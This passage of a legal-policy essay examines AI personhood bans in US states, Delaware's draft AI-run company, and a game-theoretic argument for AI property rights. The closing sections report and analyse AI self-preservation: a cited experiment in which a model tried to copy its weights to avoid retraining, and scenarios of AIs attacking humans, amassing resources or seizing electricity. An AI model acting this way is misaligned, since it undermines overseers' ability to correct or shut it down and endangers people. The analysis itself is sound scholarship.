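The worry about wealth is harder to answer. When people die, their heirs divide, spend and pay tax on what they leave, but an AI agent need not die. English kings had a similar problem with the medieval Church, which never died and so never owed the payments that fell due on a landholder's death. The Statutes of Mortmain of 1279 and 1290 restricted transfers of land to the Church for this reason. A modern company can also last for centuries, but its shareholders are mostly mortal people, or institutions that hold the shares for them. An AI agent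 that owned shares outright would have no such person behind it, and its fortune could compound indefinitely.

Brakel adds that an AI system can become thousands or millions of near-identical copies overnight, all with much the same interests. This would be disastrous in an election with one vote per person. It matters less in a company, where votes follow shares, so a thousand copies with one share each have no more votes than one copy with a thousand shares. But the copies could earn money faster than a single agent and use it to buy shares.

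An AI agent could benefit from a company's rights without being a legal person itself. US companies can spend money to influence elections, and Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, warns that an AI running a company would inherit all such rights. Strictly speaking, the company would keep the rights and the agent would control how they were used, but the practical effect would be the one Hoel fears. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, instead expects AI personhood to entrench the political power of AI developers.

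Many sponsors also have a religious reason. Claggett told Evans that humans bear God's image and that a machine, however well made, does not. Voters seem to agree with the sponsors' conclusion, whatever their reasons. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered voters wanted AI always treated as a tool that humans control, while 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

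### Ohio's House Bill 469

Claggett's bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, goes further than any exclusion law a state has enacted. It covers ownership, company office and liability in separate clauses.

The property clause, section 1357.05, denies AI systems recognition as entities capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to" property, including financial accounts and digital assets. The part about ownership restates existing law, but "controlling" is new and its effect is less clear. The clause concerns what the law recognises, and Austin Strohacker, an attorney at Ohio's Legislative Service Commission, also reads it this way in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). The clause does not forbid giving an agent the keys to a wallet, and the bill sets no penalty for doing so.

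The clause then attributes everything that an AI system generates or manages to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". A court dealing with an ownerless agent that holds assets would at least have a rule to start from. But different people may have developed, deployed and operated the agent, and the bill does not rank them. The clause is also too broad. If Ana let a firm's agent manage her 1,000 shares, a literal reading would attribute her shares to the firm. A court would probably reject that reading, but the wording leaves room to argue for it.

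Section 1357.04 would bar AI systems from serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a company, partnership or other legal entity, and would void any such appointment. This would rule out an Ohio version of Delaware's proposed AIC, which an AI agent would manage. It would not stop a human manager from following an agent's advice every time. The bill doesn't mention authority to vote on someone else's behalf either, so Ana could still let an agent fill in her voting form. She could probably also make it the delegate for her tokens, unless a court thought a delegate's role was "similar" to a manager's.

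Under the liability clauses, an AI system cannot bear liability, and any attempt to hold it liable is void. Responsibility for harm falls on the owner or user who "directed or employed the AI", even if someone misused it. Developers and manufacturers may be liable if a defect in the system caused the harm. Owners must supervise any system that could foreseeably affect people's welfare, property or safety, and failing to do so may count as negligence. Calling a system "aligned" does not excuse anyone from liability.

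"Owner" here means the owner of the AI system, including any person or company that creates, controls, deploys or operates it. A developer can therefore also be an owner, which is hard to reconcile with the narrower rule for developers.

Parent companies get more protection than Claggett's speeches might suggest. Under section 1357.11, a parent or key stakeholder is liable for violations only if the plaintiff proves one of several kinds of abuse, such as deliberately underfunding a subsidiary to avoid paying damages or using a corporate structure to deflect liability. A plaintiff who can prove such abuse could often pierce the corporate veil under ordinary company law.

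The bill also declares AI systems "nonsentient", bars them from marrying, and requires owners and developers to report serious incidents.

At the committee hearings, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI supported the bill, saying it would close a loophole that lets a company deploy an agent and then deny responsibility for it. TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI firms, opposed it. According to Evans, TechNet argued that product liability law already covers defective design and that the new rules would mostly create litigation. Cory Scott of Cleveland State University disagreed that existing law covers such defects, since software is generally not a tangible product, but thought the bill's definition of AI was broad enough to include spellcheck and GPS navigation. Claggett promised to narrow the definition.

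The Ohio House of Representatives' record for *House Bill 469* listed three committee hearings as of July 2026, the last on 13 November 2025, and no vote. If the bill does not pass by the end of 2026, when the current General Assembly ends, it will have to start again.

### What other states have enacted

| State | Position | Express ban on ownership | Express ban on office | Personhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
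| Idaho | Law since 2022 | No | No | Nobody may grant it to AI |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | No | No | "Person" excludes AI |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | No, but personhood includes legal rights | No | Government bodies may not grant or recognise it |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | No | No | "Person" excludes AI, software and machines |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House in 2026, apparently not enacted | None in the sponsor's account | None in the sponsor's account | Would deny it to AI |
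| Ohio | In committee when last recorded | Yes | Yes | Would deny it to AI |

None of the four enacted laws mentions shares, tokens or company directors. They bar AI systems from legal ownership only indirectly, because an owner has to be a person. They do not address whether an AI system may control a wallet or be authorized to vote on someone else's behalf.

Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", and preserves the status of companies and other entities that Idaho recognised before July 2022. Because a new kind of entity such as the AIC did not exist then, an Idaho court might have to decide whether it is in effect a form of personhood for AI.

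Utah's law is the most thorough. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars any governmental entity from granting legal personhood to AI or recognising it. Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or any other legal person, which surely include the right to own property. The ban binds courts and the legislature itself, according to the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), which asks a Utah court to strike the law down as vague and unconstitutional.

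North Dakota almost passed something similar. An early draft from the North Dakota Legislative Assembly would have denied AI and corporations personhood and "any right personhood entails". Legislators replaced this with a definition. Under the Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, "person" in the state's code covers individuals, organisations and government bodies but not AI. Tennessee's law works the same way. FastDemocracy's *HB 849* records that it became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April 2026, after a 93 to 2 vote on the House version. Its sponsors had complained about robot chief executives, but the law has no clause on company office. Its main effect on companies may be to weaken the argument that software counts as a "person" where a statute lets any person be a member or manager.

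Oklahoma's House passed HB 3546 by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The bill would simply deny personhood to AI systems and other inanimate objects, according to the House's *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026). LegiList's *HB 3546* shows the bill awaiting a floor vote on 21 April and no action after that. The regular session ended in May, and AI Frontiers did not list Oklahoma in September among the states with enacted laws, so the bill very probably died.

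Published counts differ partly because they were made at different times. Tony Rost, in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, found at least nine states with laws or bills and listed Tennessee's as pending. AI Frontiers counted bills in twelve states since 2022, four of them enacted. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, counts only Idaho and Utah, because North Dakota's definition does not forbid anyone to grant personhood. Tennessee's would not count by that test either, so the total is four if such definitions count and two if they do not. The total may rise again. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic legislator in Kentucky, is preparing a bill that would also stop defendants from using AI as a shield from criminal liability.

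### Two agents that a ban would have to reach

Suppose an LLC owns $5 million of listed shares, and its only member is Tom, who gets $200 a month for the use of his name. The operating agreement requires the company to follow an AI agent's decisions, including those on how to vote the shares.

The enacted laws don't cover this arrangement, because the LLC is a legal person and owns the shares, while the agent controls them and claims no rights. AI Frontiers notes more generally that exclusion laws leave open whether something that is not a person can run a corporation. Linda Halsey, a legal scholar whom Liebman cites, has urged Idaho to repeal its ban, arguing that it conflicts with the personhood of "autonomous corporations" operated through AI. Judging by the ban's wording alone, the conflict looks slight for an ordinary LLC.

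Ohio's bill would do better, because section 1357.04 would void the agent's appointment if the LLC had made it manager. But Tom's lawyer would presumably name Tom as manager instead, and a court would have to decide whether the agent's position was a "similar role". If the LLC were formed in Delaware, an Ohio court might not apply the clause to its management, since courts generally apply the law of the state that formed a company to its internal affairs.

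The liability clauses would certainly apply to the LLC, which deploys the agent, but it is less clear whether they would apply to Tom. If he counts as the agent's "owner", he would have a duty to supervise it, and never looking at what it did could be negligence. But an owner has to create, control or operate the system or exercise some other authority over it, and the operating agreement gives Tom no such authority. The agreement that leaves him unable to restrain the agent might therefore also protect him from paying for its mistakes. A victim could still sue the LLC for its $5 million, but the agent could go on voting the shares in the meantime.

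Suppose an agent runs on sealed hardware abroad and generated its own key, so that no human has a copy. It holds 100,000 ENS tokens, enough to submit a proposal to the DAO's governor contract. The contract checks signatures, not legal status, so denying the agent personhood would not stop it from submitting one. Ohio's property clause covers digital assets and would attribute the tokens to whoever developed, deployed or operated the agent. If that person lived in Ohio, a court could order them to give up the tokens, but they could not sign the transfer without the key. The court could also make them pay for harm the agent caused, which might discourage other developers from releasing similar agents. No clause would reach an anonymous developer in another country, and the contract would count the agent's votes in either case.

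### Banks, exchanges and share registers

Supporters reasonably reply that an agent can evade a statute more easily than it can do without banks, brokers and exchanges. Listed shares are the clearest case, because an agent abroad cannot buy them without a broker, and the broker has to identify its customer. Tokenised shares are also controlled, since DTC's tokens move only between registered wallets and DTC can take them back. Converting crypto to dollars usually requires an exchange, which also checks identities, and the issuers of the main dollar stablecoins can freeze tokens at a given address.

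A ban could work fairly well at keeping an agent that has no human acting for it out of the stock market. It would do much less in a DAO, because an agent that already has its tokens and pays for its servers in crypto may have no reason to use an exchange.

A human nominee who owns and manages a company on an AI agent's behalf can pass every check. When the bank asks who owns the company and who manages it, the nominee can truthfully name himself as both. These checks establish who owns an asset or holds a position on paper, but not who decides what happens to it. A ban on AI ownership enforced through banks and brokers would therefore catch agents without a nominee and give everyone else a reason to hire one.

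### Narrower rules

If the main aim is to stop companies from blaming their software, a state can legislate for that directly, as California has. Under a law Kalantry describes, defendants in civil cases there cannot argue that an AI system acted autonomously. This rules out Air Canada's defence without deciding anything about personhood, but it does not address the worry about wealth whose owner never dies.

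Requiring a human beneficiary would address that worry. The law would let an agent control assets only if a named person was entitled to what they earned. Trust law generally requires a beneficiary for private trusts, partly so that somebody can take the trustee to court. The person would have to be entitled to the profits, because otherwise Tom's $200 a month might qualify. Even a real beneficiary might have no say in how the agent voted.

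In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) recommend going further and requiring natural persons to control AI systems. For an LLC, a rule could guarantee that its human owner always keeps the power to replace the agent, whatever the operating agreement provides. That would defeat both Tom's contract and the memberless LLC, although it could not make Tom use the power.

They also want AI systems registered, with decisions that a court can read. A register of agent-controlled assets would apply the same idea to property, by making account holders and companies declare when an agent decides how to trade or vote, which banks don't currently ask. Tom would have to declare the agent or lie, and a penalty for lying might make his $200 less attractive. The definition would be hard to write, because it would need to cover someone who approves an agent's every suggestion without reading it,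 but not someone who uses a spreadsheet. A definition of AI as wide as Ohio's would fill the register with ordinary software.

AI Frontiers suggests barring AI systems only from particular activities, such as voting in elections, opening bank accounts or trading on the stock market. The last two bans would be enforceable, but they would still need a rule about nominal owners.

### Settling moral status too early

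The most common objection to exclusion laws is that legislators are deciding a scientific and moral question they can't answer. Rost cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30% that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. None of the laws Rost examined has an expiry date or provides for a scientific review. Rost proposes a ten-year sunset clause, or a requirement that legislators reconsider if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed.

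Supporters can answer that a legislature may repeal a statute at any time. They might also dislike a sunset clause because it sets a fixed date for reopening the question. Hoel expects companies, and AI systems themselves, to push for personhood, and they would know from a sunset clause when to push.

The objection is strong against Ohio's declaration that AI systems are nonsentient "for all purposes", but much weaker against a ban on owning property. Companies own property although nobody thinks they are conscious, so a legislature can give or refuse that right without a view on consciousness. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), which defends rights for AI systems that qualify as natural persons, makes the same distinction. It argues that an AI-run corporation would exist only as a creation of law, and that a government could dissolve it at its discretion. Utah's law refuses AI the rights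 of individuals and of companies in one sentence, without distinguishing between them. Ohio's could keep the distinction if Claggett deleted the clause on sentience and left the clauses on property, office and liability unchanged.

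## The case for registered companies run by AI agents

A draft bill in Delaware would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), a legal entity managed by an AI agent and owned by a single member. The AIC, not the agent, would be a legal person, so it could legally own shares or tokens while the agent controlled them.

### Why give software a company

John Nay of Norm Ai and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, argued publicly for the AIC in July 2026. They think AI agents will sign contracts and pay suppliers whatever legislators do, because the technology already allows it, and that a ban would drive this business offshore and "onto anonymous infrastructure beyond the reach of any court". A company registered in Delaware has an address for legal papers, money that a court can seize and an owner whose name is on file. The state can also attach conditions to registration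 and close a company that breaks them.

Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware committee that proposed the bill, made a similar argument at a meeting in June. According to Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, Callahan said that Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to stock trading platforms, and that no party is clearly accountable when agents' transactions go wrong. That overstates the gap in the law, since a bank is already responsible for its own agent's trades. The law does have a gap for agents with no identifiable owner, but anyone who releases such an agent is very unlikely to apply to Delaware for a registration number.

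The main weakness in the argument is that the AIC is voluntary. Nothing in the draft stops people from letting an agent run an ordinary LLC, as customers of Meow and ClawBank already can. Delaware therefore has to attract the businesses it wants to supervise, so it offers them exemptions from some state rules and a liability shield for the owner.

The people making the case also stand to gain from it. Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership developing the framework. Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee that admits companies to the test, and told the June meeting that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Taxes and fees from companies already bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and each AIC would pay $1,000 a year. These interests are a reason to check the argument against the text of the bill, though they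 don't make the argument wrong.

### What the draft provides

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would set up a regulatory sandbox, in which officials let selected firms try something under relaxed rules for a limited time. Only firms in the sandbox could form an AIC.

A committee would decide whom to admit. Its ten voting members would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court. Applicants would have to describe their test and its risks, list every Delaware rule they want to be exempt from and swear that they can shut the agent down. They presumably couldn't swear this about an agent in sealed hardware with a key that no human holds. The agency that enforces a rule could veto an exemption from it, and the committee couldn't grant exemptions from criminal or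 consumer protection law. It would normally have 30 days to decide, and its decisions would be final.

An AIC has exactly one member. The chapter on AICs allows the member to be an individual or a Delaware corporation, LLC, limited partnership or statutory trust, but the chapter on the sandbox allows only entities. During the test, Ana could not own an AIC directly and would need something like an LLC to own it for her. The public certificate of formation names the member, which Ohio's LLC form doesn't require. An AIC that loses its member dissolves, and the operating agreement can't change that rule, so an AIC can't be Bayern's company with no members.

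The member designates an AI agent to run the business as the AIC's manager. The operating agreement must summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training. The member can change any of these, but must amend the agreement if the change would make the summary incorrect. If an AIC has no agent, the member must run the business and appoint another agent within 30 days.

The agent must document "any action" it takes in a signed record, which could mean thousands of records a day for an agent that trades. Participants must keep their records, including all of the agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after leaving the sandbox, and state officials can inspect them.

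**Knowledge and intent.** Many legal claims depend on the defendant's state of mind. Fraud generally requires that the defendant knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, and a company might argue that its software doesn't know anything. The draft therefore presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended every act it took and the consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. If an agent reads a report that a batch of pumps is cracked and then sells them as sound, the buyer would not have to prove that the agent understood the report. "Can derive" is a very broad phrase for a model trained on much of the internet. Courts usually let a defendant rebut a presumption, but the draft doesn't explain what would count as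 rebuttal. The presumptions don't apply to the member.

**Capital.** An AIC must be able to stay in business, have enough capital for what it does and pay its debts as they fall due. Its assets must exceed its liabilities plus a minimum capital amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or near-cash assets. The Secretary of State sets the minimum, and the draft gives no figure, although the protection for people who deal with an AIC depends heavily on how high the minimum is.

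An AIC's member can dissolve it. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC that is short of capital, acts outside its stated purpose, breaks the law or has had no agent for 30 days. The sandbox's administrator (the Secretary of State or someone the Secretary appoints) can also order dissolution immediately, without going to court, on reasonable grounds to believe that the participant is about to break the rules or harm Delaware's residents. This power is much stronger than any that officials have over an ordinary LLC.

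Each test can last up to 24 months, and the sandbox closes 30 months after it opens. The Act expires 36 months after enactment. The committee's final report is due within six months of the end of the last test and may come after the Act has expired, so legislators may have to decide whether to extend the Act before they have read the results.

### A $2 million loss

Suppose Ana forms Ana Holdings LLC, which becomes the member of Coldchain AIC. Coldchain's agent books refrigerated lorries for food companies. Coldchain has $400,000 in cash and no debts, so it meets the $250,000 minimum capital set by the Secretary of State. The agent then books unrefrigerated lorries by mistake. A wholesaler loses $2 million of frozen fish and wins a judgment for the full amount.

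Coldchain pays its $400,000. Who owes the other $1.6 million is surprisingly unclear.

Under the shield clause, a member is not liable for the AIC's debts, "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise", merely for being the member. But other clauses require the member to put in more capital whenever the AIC needs it to pass the test, and let the AIC's creditors enforce that duty. With a $2 million debt, Coldchain needs assets of more than $2.25 million to pass the test. Ana Holdings would have to add at least $1.85 million, and Coldchain could then pay the wholesaler in full.

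| Outcome in court | Coldchain's money | Ana Holdings' money | Wholesaler's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shield prevails | $400,000 | None | $1.6 million |
| The duty to add capital prevails, and Ana Holdings has $5 million | $400,000 | $1.6 million | None |
| The duty to add capital prevails, and Ana Holdings has $300,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 | $1.3 million |

The wording seems to favour the wholesaler. Ordinary LLC statutes also combine a shield with contributions that creditors can sometimes enforce, and courts see no contradiction, because the member is paying what it promised to the company rather than the company's debt. But those members usually promise a fixed sum, whereas a duty to restore an AIC's capital after any loss, however large, would leave hardly any limited liability. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the draft's principal author, clearly intended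 something else, and told Spotlight Delaware that the shield is "like any limited liability company". A court might follow that intention by asking only whether Coldchain had enough capital when the agent booked the lorries. The drafters should add a sentence to settle the question.

Ana pays nothing in any of these cases unless she personally did something wrong. Because the sandbox admits only entities as members, every human owner has at least two layers of limited liability. Applicants must prove that they themselves have enough capital, but the draft doesn't expressly require them to keep it.

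Ana Holdings has less protection if Coldchain was short of capital before the accident. Suppose it had withdrawn $200,000 the week before, leaving Coldchain with $200,000. It could properly have taken a little under $150,000, so if it knew the payment broke the rules, it owes Coldchain the excess of about $50,000. It also loses the clause that protects a member from claims that the AIC was merely its instrument or agent. The wholesaler would still have to win such a claim under ordinary law, and *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil* (Barnard and Oh, 2026) says the law on holding a company's owners liable "lacks coherence and consistency". An owner who keeps enough money in an AIC avoids that uncertainty, which may be the most valuable part of the shield.

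Even if the AIC has enough capital, the member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law. It is also liable if it allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's statement of purpose. This second exception could matter a great deal because the member can read all of the agent's records. If Coldchain's purpose is road freight and its agent has been chartering ships for three months, the wholesaler's lawyer will argue that anyone who looked at the records would have known. Owners who never look therefore risk liability, which gives them a reason to supervise their agents that owners of an ordinary LLC don't have.

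The draft permits insurance but does not require it. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* suggests that the AIC could pose an entirely new challenge for insurers that cover directors and officers.

### Whether an AIC could own and vote shares

The Delaware General Assembly draft has no clause on shares in other companies or how to vote them. But an AIC may have any lawful purpose except banking, and may do whatever is "necessary or convenient" to pursue it. An AIC formed to invest could therefore own shares, and its agent would decide how to vote them. A company that refused to accept an AI agent as Ana's proxy would have less reason to refuse this agent's instructions, because a statute would make the agent the shareholder's manager.

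Ana Holdings would own the AIC, but it would have less say over the votes than a parent company has under Meow's arrangement. The draft defines the member's interest as a right to profits and distributions, not a right to tell the agent how to vote. Ana Holdings could write a voting policy into the operating agreement, which the agent must follow. Without such a policy, it would have to alter the agent or dissolve the AIC, and the meeting might be over by then. Ana Holdings would keep control of lawsuits. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe an AIC that can sue "at the agent's direction", but under the June draft only the member can bring a case to enforce the AIC's rights, so an agent that voted against a merger could not challenge it in court.

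The draft bars an AIC from being the member of another AIC, presumably to keep agents from owning chains of companies. But a Delaware corporation can be a member, and no clause restricts who owns the corporation. Suppose Investor AIC buys 60% of Birch Corporation, which is the member of Freight AIC. Investor AIC's agent can then elect Birch's directors, who choose the agent that runs Freight AIC. Birch's human directors would still be between the two agents, but Investor AIC's agent could vote them out.

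If an LLC took Birch's place, there would be no directors either. An AIC could own and manage an LLC, and that LLC could be the member of a second AIC. The draft would still require individuals as contacts for the committee and the AIC's registered agent, but they would not need to own anything or make decisions.

A chain like this normally has a human owner at the top, but it might not need one. If Ana transferred her interest in Ana Holdings to Coldchain, Coldchain would own Ana Holdings, Ana Holdings would still be Coldchain's member, and no human would own either company. This is a new form of Bayern's pair of LLCs that own each other. Coldchain would still have the same member, so neither the draft's rules on transferring a member's interest nor its rule dissolving an AIC without a member would apply. The member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, but only the member can sue in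 the AIC's name, so probably nobody would enforce them.

A court might refuse to recognize the circular ownership. Delaware's corporate statute already prevents a subsidiary corporation from voting shares in its parent, and a judge could extend that principle. The administrator could also dissolve Coldchain as contrary to public policy. Both remedies depend on somebody noticing the arrangement, and the draft itself does not require participants to report a change in the member's ownership. A better rule would bar every AIC from holding any interest, direct or indirect, in a company that is an AIC's member. That would prevent both the circular ownership and the chain through Birch.

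The sandbox's rules make some of this unlikely during the test. The committee could reject an applicant whose AIC planned to buy shares, or admit it on condition that the AIC did not vote them. An AIC may also test its business only with entities, and must first give each one its member's name, its registration number and the test's end date. A buyer on a stock exchange doesn't know who the seller is, so an AIC could hardly comply when buying listed shares, but it could easily buy new shares directly from a private company. Chains of ownership through private companies are therefore more likely in the sandbox than AICs with stakes in Apple or Ford. But these limits are in the chapter on the sandbox, and Patibanda-Sanchez hopes eventually to take the AIC "out of the sandbox" and into Delaware's permanent law. If legislators did that without adding new limits, an AIC could buy listed shares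 like any other company.

### Too much protection, or too little

Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, objects to shielding the owners at all and asks why anyone would want "a legal entity designed to protect the owners of Skynet from liability". Skynet is the AI system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, raised a milder objection in comments to the *Financial Times*. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), he considers the shield too generous and its justification underdeveloped.

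One reply is Zeberkiewicz's comparison with an LLC, whose owners are not automatically liable for what its managers do either. But if an LLC's driver runs somebody over, the victim can sue the driver as well as the LLC. An AIC's agent has no money and nobody can sue it, so the victim has one fewer defendant unless the agent's developer is also at fault. The capital requirement has to make up for this. A minimum of $10,000 would be too low to do so, but a minimum of $10 million would keep most applicants away.

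Jenkins reports the opposite doubt from Ann Lipton, a law professor, who questions whether an AIC would give its owner the intended protection. The draft supports that doubt in at least two places besides the duty to add capital. The member can be liable for business it should have known about, and it remains liable for its own conduct. The wholesaler could argue that Ana Holdings was negligent in choosing an agent that could not tell a refrigerated lorry from an ordinary one. The shield would not clearly stop that claim, because it covers liability for being the AIC's member or for using the AIC as an instrument, while the claim would be about the member's own carelessness.

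If Lipton is right, Jenkins has less to worry about, but Delaware has to give businesses a reason to register. They can already put an agent in charge of an LLC without minimum capital, a record of every action or an official who can close the company down, so they would accept those burdens only for something an LLC lacks. With a weak liability shield, the main attraction would be the exemptions from state rules, and nobody yet knows what those would be. Callahan told Spotlight Delaware that the committee would find out when people applied. A strong shield might draw in more businesses, but it would leave the people they harm with less protection. I expect the first applicants to be firms that want Delaware's approval for something they could mostly do already, and testing them would reveal little about the anonymous agents that Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez warn about.

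Secrecy is another concern. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez want to test autonomous business "in daylight", but Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, points out that many of the records companies submit would be exempt from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. The committee's members would also have to keep them confidential. Officials and law enforcement could see how an AIC's agent had behaved, and a firm dealing with the AIC would receive the basic disclosures. But other shareholders in a company where the AIC voted would have no right under the draft to see its records, even if its votes decided the board election.

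The bill was still a draft on 19 November 2026, when Quinn reported that nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly. Cyndie Romer, a state representative on the sandbox subcommittee, had said in June that legislators would not consider it until 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. It may also face federal opposition. On 26 October James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents on safety assessments and on the industry's part in the plan. TechSpot reports that Comer warned the investigation could lead to a federal law restricting state AI initiatives, and that Meyer's office was reviewing the letter.

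## The case for letting AI systems own property

An AIC would own its assets, but a single member would own the AIC. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein want some AI systems to own property, make contracts and sue in their own names, rather than through an entity that someone else owns. They propose legal ownership, which goes further than control of a wallet. If an AI system earned 1,000 shares under their proposal, neither its developer nor its user could take them away.

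This argument for letting AI systems own property is about human safety and doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious. It concerns systems that would be roughly as capable as people, able to carry out long plans, and have some goals that humans don't want them to have. Its proponents think such systems don't exist yet.

### Why both sides would attack

An AI company can delete or retrain its systems at will. It has good reason to do so if a system shares 40% of the company's goals and a replacement would share 80%. A system that can foresee this has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve its own goals once deleted. Governments would back the company, so the system might treat people in general as opponents.

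Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, humans and AIs. Each can attack the other or leave it alone. Attacks by humans include shutting AIs down or retraining them. An attack by AIs is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals.

| Humans | AIs | Without rights (humans, AIs) | With rights to trade (humans, AIs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 1,000, 1,000 |
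| Attack | Peace | 5,000, 0 | 5,000, 0 |
| Peace | Attack | 0, 5,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| Peace | Peace | 3,000, 3,000 | 3 each per trade, for as long as they trade |

If AIs have no rights, they and humans are in a prisoner's dilemma. Humans do better by attacking, whether or not the AIs attack. If the AIs are peaceful, attacking gives humans a payoff of 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if the AIs attack, fighting back gives humans 1,000 instead of nothing. The AIs face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given each side 3,000.

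The argument depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. A surprise attack must have a higher payoff than peace, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible. There is some evidence that AI systems resist retraining. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) cites an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, tried to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) to another location in 35 to 80% of runs in one setting. It did so in 0.5% of runs when it had no information about the new training. Sekatskaya concludes that control by threat leads to deception, and proposes a social contract under which AI systems would own their weights and computing power. The experiment supports the claim that a model may resist retraining, but it can't show that a model would benefit from attacking humans.

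Threatening AIs with punishment doesn't change their incentives, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose, but banning deletion might. Suppose that under a ban, humans who exploit AIs get 3,500 and the AIs get 1,500. An AI then does better by obeying than by fighting, which earns it 1,000. But if a surprise attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, no split works, because the AIs would need more than 1,000, leaving humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. Humans would also be tempted to repeal a ban that cost them money.

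### From small trades to peace

Trade makes both sides richer. An AI system might, for example, design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. A court can enforce that contract, but it couldn't enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because no court would be left to hear the case if the AI broke it. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns, and the right to sue protects it from people who try to extort its work instead of paying for it.

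Each trade earns each side 3, so after 1,667 trades each has 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that peace now yields more than any other strategy.

This step is flawed because the model treats 5,000 as the attacker's total for the whole game, so an AI that attacked after 1,667 trades would lose everything it had earned from them. A real attacker would presumably keep those earnings. It would already have about 5,000 and could gain 5,000 more by attacking, while another trade would add only 3. Only the trades it still expects to make, not its past earnings, can give it a reason to hold back.

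Future trades can be worth more than 5,000 if the players are patient enough. The article ignores discounting and says that including it would generally just require more trades. That is wrong if the discount is constant. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, trading for ever is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which is more than 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. At 0.999, it is worth 3,000, so no number of trades is enough. The discount also has to cover the risk that trade will end, perhaps because a newer AI makes one side's work worthless. Players who trade daily can discount the future by about 20% a year and still meet the condition, which seems achievable, but players who trade once a year can discount it by only 0.06%.

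The model understates the value of peace by leaving out the 3,000 that each side gets from being left alone, which the players would presumably still get while trading. Adding it back lowers the required *d* to 0.9985. But the model also keeps the prize for attacking at 5,000 even as trade makes both sides richer. A richer victim is worth more to an attacker, so the value of future trade would also have to grow to deter an attack.

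Trade also prevents attacks only if it has no known end. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would attack then. Expecting this, each would have a reason to attack one trade earlier, and so on back to the first trade. Salib and Goldstein accept this and assume that trade can continue indefinitely.

Even then, peace is only one of two stable outcomes, because a player who expects an attack still does better by attacking. If peace is worth 5,001, a player has to be 99.9% sure that the other side won't attack before peace is worth the risk, but 17% is enough if peace is worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein think that humans could build this confidence by granting rights early, while they could still easily exploit AI systems. This would be more convincing than a promise because humans would be giving something up.

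They also point to evidence from human conflicts. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1914, and the article lists the First World War as a possible case of a country attacking before its rival grew stronger.

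### When the AI no longer needs to trade

An AI system might keep the rules only while it is weak, and it could use its property to buy chips, research or weapons until humans could no longer threaten it. Salib and Goldstein take this objection seriously and offer several replies.

Their reply about the cost of war uses an example in which a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more. If the AIs' chance of winning rose to 90%, they could still gain from peace, but they would expect 72% from a war and so would demand at least that much. Humans could then keep at most 28%, so a stronger AI may leave them with much less even if there is no war.

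The other reply is comparative advantage. An AI that does everything better than people may still hire them if its own time is worth more elsewhere. If a shortage of chips limits the AI, it might pay people to maintain its servers and save its chips for work it values more, since people don't need chips to live. The argument fails if energy is the limit, because people need energy too. The AI would then do best to take over the world's electricity supply and leave people to die without it.

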